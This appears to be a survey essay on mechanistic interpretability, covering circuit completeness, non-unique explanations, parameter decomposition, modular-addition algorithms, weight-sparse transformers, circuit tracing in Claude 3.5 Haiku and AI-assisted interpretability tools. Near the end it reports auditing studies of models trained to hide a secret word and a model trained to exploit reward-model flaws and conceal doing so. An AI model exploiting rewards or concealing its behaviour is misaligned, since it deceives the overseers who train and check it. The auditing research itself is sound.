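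Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether their circuit was complete as well as faithful. They compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the two should perform equally well after every removal. The researchers couldn't check every combination, since even 26 heads have about 67 million. Removing random combinations or whole classes of heads produced only small differences. But when they searched for the worst combinations, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's normal lead.

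A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 points of the intact model's performance, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Yet the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete, because removing components at random was enough to show that it lacked some of the parts involved. Matching the model's normal performance is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete.

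### New sentences, different behaviour

If the explanation is right, repeating Mary's name should cause the model to make errors, because the circuit rules out repeated names. Wang and colleagues tested this with short passages in which John and Mary visit the store, a second sentence mentions Mary again, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. The model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. With an extra "John" in the middle instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors.

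The prediction was correct, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit. They also could not fully explain what happened inside the model when it failed as they had predicted. The S-inhibition heads now drew on the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which had not happened in any of the sentences the researchers had analysed.

The induction heads show the risk of reusing explanations from other tasks. They usually copy tokens, but in this circuit their output mainly signals the position of the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. A catalogue that listed only copying would mislead a team about what these heads contribute here. To combine explanations of parts, the team would have to know what each part does in every context, or at least be able to recognise when a context is new.

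### One small network with 45,543 interpretations

Even a complete and carefully tested set of inputs might not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to examine a huge number of candidate explanations. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

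There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps. A mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify which steps the network uses and where they take place.

Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations of each neuron in these circuits. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

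They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two methods for computing XOR and looking for places where the network might carry them out. A method passed if changing its intermediate steps had exactly the same effect as making the matching changes to the network's activations. Both methods passed, in a total of 159 placements. Most of the explanations from the two searches were incompatible.

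The problem grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers were enlarged from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

If two researchers explain neighbouring parts of a network, each might choose a valid explanation that does not fit the other's. Explaining more of the network at once should rule out some of these explanations. Méloux and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained networks to compute several logical functions in parallel. The number of valid explanations fell as they added functions, up to four, then showed no clear change. A large language model performs far more tasks and might therefore have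 fewer valid explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates to check.

Some philosophers doubt that a network must have a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that every network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any of these as the only real level. Similarly, researchers might choose a short list of features for one purpose and a longer list for another. Williams and colleagues would judge each choice by how well it helps people explain, predict and change what the network does.

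This is a good answer to the worry that different autoencoders produce lists of different lengths. It works less well for the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. They accept that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But a team that wants to combine its findings needs to choose parts that fit together, even if a different set would have served equally well.

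### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Interpretability researchers usually can't check their explanations against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried popular neuroscience methods on a system that people already understood, the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. A microprocessor certainly has a compact description, whereas Kording and Lillicrap later argued that a trained network may not.

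The processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. Small stores called registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds or subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of simple logic gates, which are made of transistors. Electrical engineering students learn this design without memorising what each transistor does.

Jonas and Kording disabled the processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still produce the first image of each game, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to the brain.

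| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed to start | 186 |
| Two games failed to start | 200 |
| All three games failed to start | 1,560 |

The 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, which one game happened to need at that point and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors. A different set of games would probably have produced a different list.

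Recording the chip's activity was no more successful. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew these transistors did not directly control brightness. An analysis of which regions influenced each other found some real connections but missed others, including an obvious one between the accumulator, which stores results, and the registers. When the researchers summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six patterns, some patterns matched the processor's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are important, but finding them did not reveal how the processor carries out an instruction.

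The experiment suggests that near-decomposability is not enough. The processor has clear modules at several levels, and Jonas and Kording had complete data about it, but their methods did not recover its design. They studied single transistors or broad patterns of activity, while the design is easiest to understand in terms of adders and registers, which lie between those two levels.

Interpretability researchers can reply that their experiments are more precise. They can change the information a component sends along one route and leave everything else alone, rather than destroying the component. Wang and colleagues also isolated one task by comparing sentences that differed only in the names they contained. This is close to what Jonas and Kording recommend, since they say disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they could have controlled exactly what code the processor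 was running.

Researchers need good ideas about what to look for as well as precise experiments. Jonas and Kording could already change any transistor in their simulation of the processor, but they say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that the processor had them. Wang and colleagues chose a task with an obvious three-step solution, which made it easier to guess what the heads might be doing. Precise experiments will help less with behaviour that nobody knows how to break into steps.

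### Looking for parts that add up

Some researchers now try to find the parts automatically, and to choose them so that they can be put back together. Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders divide up its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for a network's mechanisms because training stores what the network learns there. The first parameter decomposition methods worked mainly on toy networks. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied a new version to a four-layer language model with about 67 million weights, decomposing all but the weights that convert words into activations and back.

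The method splits each grid of weights into simple pieces. Each piece detects one direction in the incoming activations and adds a matching amount of another direction to the output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements for the pieces. They have to add up to the original weights, each has to be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Researchers should also be able to remove any combination of the pieces the network doesn't need for that input without changing the output.

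Bushnaq and colleagues explain the last requirement with a fake decomposition. It has a separate piece for each training example, which produces the right output for that example and is switched off for all others, and one leftover piece that makes the total match the original weights. This decomposition would reproduce every training output, but only as a list of answers, without showing how the network finds them. It fails the removal test because restoring some of the pieces meant for other examples would interfere with the output.

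The same requirement prevents a test from missing two pieces whose effects cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5. A test that always removed them together would wrongly suggest that neither is necessary.

If the pieces pass this test, explanations of single inputs can be combined. Suppose a network needs one set of pieces for a sentence about Mary and another for a line of code. A network containing both sets should still give the right output for each. Researchers could then add more inputs, explain whole behaviours, and eventually approach an explanation of the entire model.

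Bushnaq and colleagues obtained about 10,000 active pieces. The model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles, and some spanned several attention heads. The researchers traced how the model uses the pieces to choose between words such as "his" and "her" and to close brackets. They also edited one piece by hand to change which emoticons the model predicted. These results are encouraging signs that the pieces correspond to something real in the network.

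The pieces only partly pass the removal test. The researchers used a search procedure to find the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would most disrupt the model's predictions. They measured the disruption by KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
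| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A longer search therefore finds combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces that together completely change the output. With only the pieces that seemed necessary for each input, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think the pieces need to pass every possible test. An extensive search can combine many tiny, accidental effects that would almost never matter in practice, and requiring the pieces to withstand it might rule out good explanations. They suggest asking which removals a researcher might realistically want to make. They don't know how much robustness is enough for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the whole, and they think the present method can be substantially improved.

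*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the method has so far been demonstrated only on models 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models for which researchers have published collections of autoencoders. *Targeted Recovery* reduces the work by finding only the pieces that a network uses on a chosen set of data. This could be very useful for studying one behaviour, but it no longer attempts to cover the whole network.

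Even if the pieces of a network sum to its weights, their separate effects may not sum to their combined effect. Suppose that one piece contributes −3 to a neuron's total and another contributes 5, and that the neuron replaces negative totals with zero. On their own, the pieces would produce outputs of 0 and 5, but together they produce 2 rather than 5. To explain the network, researchers therefore have to understand how the pieces interact at each neuron as well as what each piece does. Early results from Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that these interactions may be simpler than in the worst case, but the researchers have not yet worked them out in full and describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete.

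## How much of any network has been explained so far

Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining networks that learn a single task than to explaining the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The best-studied of these networks adds numbers.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm of a network that adds modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the numbers start again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network is a transformer with one layer, 512 neurons and about 227,000 weights. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first it only memorised their answers, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it began to get nearly all the other pairs right.

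The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles. It uses five circles, each with its own frequency k, which is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. On each circle, going from one number to the next means turning by k/113 of a full circle. If w stands for that angle, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Represent a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
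3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)) on each circle, and add up the scores from the five circles.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest possible score on every circle.

For 100 + 50 on the circle with frequency 14, 100 lies at 140.2° and 50 at 70.1°. Together they make 210.3°, which is exactly where 37 lies. But 45 lies only 3.2° away, so on this circle it scores almost as well. The other circles arrange the numbers differently and separate the two answers. With equal weight for every circle, the scores are:

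| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some circles more weight than others, but the principle is the same.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its already tiny error by 70%. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing their activations with that formula raised the error by only 3%. The other 79 fitted less well and kept their original activations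 in this test.

The explanation also helped the researchers study training. They measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and found that the algorithm formed gradually between about rounds 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that.

This account is nearly complete, since it covers every possible input in terms people can use. However, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that Nanda's team described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other.

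### A dispute about the middle step

To follow the trigonometric identities, a network has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this, but ordinary neurons add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained a similar network to add modulo 59, but fixed its attention so that it could not multiply in this way. The network still learned to add. They called its method the Pizza and gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda's team had described.

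The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. In the sum above, the midpoint between 140.2° and 70.1° lies at 105.1°. Doubling this angle gives 210.3°, the same as adding the original angles. But the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers move apart. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre for both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza method therefore multiplies every score on a circle by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 0.82 for 100 + 50 on the circle with frequency 14.

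Zhong and colleagues used this to tell the methods apart. When they restricted the fixed-attention network to one circle, it failed completely for certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza method predicts. Its overall accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A network with normal attention did not fail this way, so they concluded that it used the Clock.

Yip and colleagues then explained how the neurons in Pizza networks double the angle. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction, and raises the scores of answers at twice that angle. A neuron that responds most to midpoints at 105°, for example, favours answers near 210°. The neurons' preferred directions are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up their contributions therefore approximates an integral, much as adding up the areas of thin rectangles approximates the area under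 a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs once around the circle, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the factor of ⅔. Yip and colleagues confirmed this pattern in another 150 transformers. Their explanation is much shorter than a list of what the neurons do for every pair, and they count such a list as no understanding of the neurons.

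By 2024, researchers had apparently found two algorithms and had a good explanation of how the neurons carry out one of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that a single, more abstract algorithm covers both. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined two trained networks that Zhong's team had published. They plotted the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency, for every pair of numbers. The points should form a ring if the network had already added the angles, as in the Clock, or fill a disc if it had only added the positions, as in the Pizza. They found a disc in both networks.

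Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Zhong's team had relied on measurements that involve the network's final scores, which may be why they saw two algorithms. The circles at the start and the cosines at the end are not in dispute, so most of the 2023 explanation still holds. But Moisescu-Pareja's team used sums modulo 59 in their experiments, and their conclusion is recent. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still calls modular addition "fully reverse-engineered" and describes the model as composing rotations on a circle.

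The same paper explains how a transformer multiplies modulo a prime number. Earlier researchers had found that such networks seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* shows that those researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so a network can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Once researchers arrange the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents. Other parts of a network that seem unexplained may therefore be simple when researchers describe them in better terms.

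### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are harder to explain because they learn to predict Python code, which involves a huge number of tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how Gao's team trained them. After each training step, a program keeps the largest weights in each grid of weights and sets the rest to zero. The program keeps fewer weights as training goes on, over roughly the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

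The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task to a chosen standard with every other part of the model frozen at its average activation over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. When the researchers instead removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

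A small circuit still needs someone to explain it. Gao's team explained the circuits for three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. Each took about a day. They also counted the connections between each circuit's main parts and the rest of the model.

| Task | What the circuit does | Connections to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Detects the opening quotation mark and copies its type | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
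| Close a list that may contain another list | Averages a signal for opening brackets and checks whether the average is high | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
| Remember whether a variable is a string or a set | Attaches the variable's name to its type, then looks up the type by name | 100 |

In the string circuit, 32 of the 41 connections play no part in closing strings. To explain everything the circuit's few parts do, researchers would have to find out what those 32 connections contribute to other tasks. Gao's team thinks someone could probably have found the string circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that the other two circuits would be difficult to find that way.

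The explanation of the list circuit led to a surprising prediction that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket when it needs two. If a nested list has two opening brackets among its first 10 tokens (the words and symbols that the model reads), the average signal is 0.2. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no more brackets, the average falls to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 that a short, simple list would produce with one bracket in 10 tokens. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also made the model close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

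This is strong evidence for the explanation, but it comes from models that people would not normally use. A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Weight-sparse models are also new models, so explaining their circuits does not by itself explain any existing model.

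Gao's team has begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on when to write a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

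*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) went beyond circuits for chosen tasks by testing single weights in sparse models and comparing them with weights in ordinary models, including the language model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the ordinary models. This is closer to covering a whole model, but a person who understood many of the weights would still have to work out what they do together.

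### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic built a more readable stand-in, called a replacement model, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that people already use. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Lindsey and colleagues used in their study of Haiku.

The replacement model keeps the original's attention heads but replaces the blocks of neurons between them with features. The researchers found these features by training a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses features to predict a block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training rewards the transcoder for accurate predictions and penalises it for using many features at once. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features,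 of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

Ameisen and colleagues tested such a replacement model on a smaller research model with 18 layers. Its most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases, counting only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy predictions. The 50% figure does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

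The stand-in model gives a different answer from the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the difference between the two models' activations back in as "error nodes" and copy the original's attention pattern, so that the corrected version always produces the original's output. They then diagram how features influence each other and the answer, and remove the less important ones. This typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the full diagram explained.

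The diagram is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers test it on that model. In the Dallas example, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. The model also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

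Other examples were less complete. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" became active before it started the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found such planning features in only about half the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or the model may not always plan. The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can show what information the model moves from one word to another but not why. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group", "National" seemed to have almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention.

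Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a share of the prompts they chose, not a share of the model, and they decided for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also say that this figure is difficult to measure precisely, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

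Addition shows how much more there is to explain in a production model than in a small network. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers from 0 to 99. Some features estimate the rough size of the answer. Others work like entries in a table, such as the rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives an answer ending in 5. The model combines these partial answers, and almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition. The researchers could make sense of most connections between the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only by ignoring features that were inactive on these sums.

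More researchers can now use the method. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) is a software library that finds and tests such circuits, and its developers have tried it on models with up to 14 billion weights. People can therefore study more models, but they haven't necessarily explained a larger share of any one model. Barez and colleagues still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow.

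### The part that features miss

Researchers cannot interpret the error nodes, which contain everything that the features fail to reproduce. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, even with three times as many features.

In the uncorrected replacement model, a small error in one layer becomes part of the input to the next, which may then activate the wrong features. This helps explain why a model with an error of 11.5% can make different predictions from the original in half the test cases.

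Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem, since whatever they fail to reconstruct is lost when researchers replace the original activations with the reconstruction. The missing information can matter in practice, as the DeepMind team found when its probes became worse at detecting harmful requests. It may include features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned, or information that does not divide into separate features. Researchers cannot distinguish between these possibilities from the size of the error. The difference matters for a complete account because a larger autoencoder might eventually find the rare features, while the other kind of information would require a different method.

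Reducing the error does not necessarily make an explanation more faithful either. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the corrected stand-in, then compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged much more over the following layers. Larger transcoders reproduced activations more accurately but did slightly worse on this test.

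A stand-in can also reach the right result through different steps from the original model's. When a prompt asked for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a version of the method that treats each layer separately showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with a few features in the first layer. Its diagram is much easier to read, but if the original model uses the chain, it leaves out part of how the model works.

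### Why no single percentage will do

Ameisen and colleagues say the quality of their explanations is hard to reduce to one number. For example, suppose a layer passes on ten independent signals of equal size, and only one determines the answer. An explanation that reproduces the other nine has a reconstruction error of 10% but does not help predict the answer. An explanation that reproduces only the signal that determines the answer has an error of 90% but predicts every answer correctly.

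Researchers use several measures, which answer different questions.

| Measure | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How much of the activations is missing? | 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder |
| Matching predictions | Does a stand-in choose the same next token? | 50% of test cases for the 18-layer model |
| Performance recovered | Can a circuit do the task when everything else stays at its average? | Yes, to the chosen standard, for the weight-sparse circuits |
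| Causal scrubbing | Can researchers swap activations wherever the explanation implies that this makes no difference? | Not fully, for the same circuits |
| Prediction of new cases | Does the explanation predict what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs? | Yes, for long nested lists |

A wrong explanation can still score highly. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in their Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, but the Clock formula still accounted for about 75%, because the two formulas share a cosine that produces most of the variation. Someone who had only thought of the Clock might have concluded that they understood three-quarters of the network, while being wrong about its middle step.

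The way researchers award partial credit also matters. Ameisen and colleagues score their diagrams in two ways. One score credits each step according to how much of its input comes from features rather than error nodes. The other credits only influence that can be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt. For one prompt, a diagram from a transcoder that treats each layer separately scored 0.78 on the first measure and 0.37 on the second. A diagram from the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 and 0.61, so the two methods differed much more on the second measure.

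One of causal scrubbing's two requirements is that activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable, even if one is 3 and the other is 5. Gao's team tested something similar by allowing each part of a circuit only two levels of activation. Some circuits still worked and others did not. A part that fails this test isn't always hard to understand. For example, one part of the list circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

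The other requirement is that researchers should be able to replace any activations the explanation leaves out with values from any other text. This is harder to pass than freezing them at their averages. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit switches between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. Freezing it at 0 may do no harm because that removes its influence. But if researchers insert a 1 or a −1 from an unrelated text, the neuron may interfere with the circuit, which would show that the circuit works only when the neuron is inactive. Gao's team found this part of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy than the average-value test, although they argue that the weaker test is still reasonably informative. They think researchers will ultimately need some version of causal scrubbing to be fully confident in a circuit.

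Predicting new cases is closer to what most people mean by understanding, but it is hard to express as a percentage. The result depends on which cases researchers choose, and a correct prediction on an easy case is weak evidence of understanding. The prediction about long lists was impressive because few people would have expected the error without knowing about the circuit, but it tested only one explanation of one behaviour.

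Even if researchers agreed on a measure, they would have to decide what to count. In a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000, someone who counted every weight could say that 99.9% were explained before studying the model, because a zero weight does nothing. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* calls such zeros "trivially interpretable" and reports on the non-zero weights separately. Someone who counted tasks could say that Gao's team had explained three out of 20, but the team wrote those tasks itself, and the model can do many other things with Python code. Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so researchers can't say what share of its behaviour the explained examples represent.

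## Whether AI systems can supply the understanding

Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, far more than people could examine one by one. Some researchers therefore want AI systems to do the explaining. Such systems can label a network's features, put its activations into words, or run experiments on the network as a human researcher would. If they worked well enough, people could get a complete account of a network without working it out themselves.

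### Labelling features

A language model can label a feature automatically by reading passages that strongly activate it and suggesting what they have in common, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". Another model then uses the label to predict how active the feature will be at each word of some new passages. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 for neurons in GPT-2, and Barez and colleagues treat it as the classic form of automated interpretability.

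A feature's label can score well on a test without being right. Suppose a feature responds to the word "open", and most of the file-handling code in the test contains that word. A label saying that the feature responds to file handling would predict its activity well, but would fail on a story about someone opening a door. Šekrst and Geld note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers recognised this problem.

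The score also checks labels only against when a feature is active, not against what the network does with it, so even a perfect set of labels would only catalogue the network's parts. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) improves on one-off labelling with a system called InterpAgent, which tests and revises each label and keeps a record that people can check. The paper leaves how features work together in circuits to future research.

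### Putting activations into words

Other methods describe a model's activations at a particular point in a text. LatentQA, introduced in 2024, trains a language model to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a wider range of tasks.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will explain. Researchers run the original model on a text and record its activations. They then give the oracle a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", along with placeholder symbols, and add the recorded activations to the oracle's own at those symbols. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text,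 and exercises in predicting nearby words.

They then tested oracles on models with secrets. In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle, which had never trained on activations from models with secrets, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. On three of four auditing tasks, oracles did at least as well as every earlier method, including those that only question the model. But the oracle still failed to name the secret word most of the time, and it tends to give an answer anyway because it hasn't learned to express uncertainty.

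Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic built them from two copies of the model they wanted to explain. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a short text. The other, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the activation. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, because otherwise the verbaliser produced nonsense. They then rewarded the verbaliser for texts that let the reconstructor recover the activation accurately. The finished autoencoders captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

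These texts have helped people find real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. That language kept appearing in the verbaliser's descriptions long before the model began its answer, often before any obvious clue in the text. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

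In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. For example, the model had learned that reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It had also learned to conceal that it was exploiting these flaws. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could discover the cause of the model's behavior without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. However, descriptions from natural language autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

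*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used natural language autoencoders to compare models before and after extra training. The method could reveal the aim of the training before the model wrote anything. It did better than a method that only observes behaviour, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

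Describing every activation would still not give a complete account of the network. Each description covers one layer at one position and can run to about 500 tokens, so describing a single layer for a 10,000-token text could take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that the descriptions can't show how a model combines information across layers or what algorithms it uses. Olah compares activations to the contents of a computer's memory, and by that comparison the descriptions cover what is in memory but leave out the program.

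### Accurate reconstruction from false statements

Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a text can identify an activation without describing it, just as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. The reconstructor needs only enough information to identify the activation, so its success doesn't show that the text is true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence for this. It describes two autoencoders trained on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements.

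| Starting summaries | Variation captured after training | Claims that were true of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough to recover much of the activation. Training the first autoencoder to reconstruct activations also lowered the share of its claims that were true, which had been 21%. Claude Opus 4.6's autoencoder was more reliable: 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were true, as were 28% of those about people or things in it and 24% of those about details. The experiment shows that good reconstruction is poor evidence that Anthropic's descriptions are true, but it used a small model and little data, so it doesn't show that the descriptions are mostly worthless.

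An independent version of the method had the same weakness. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

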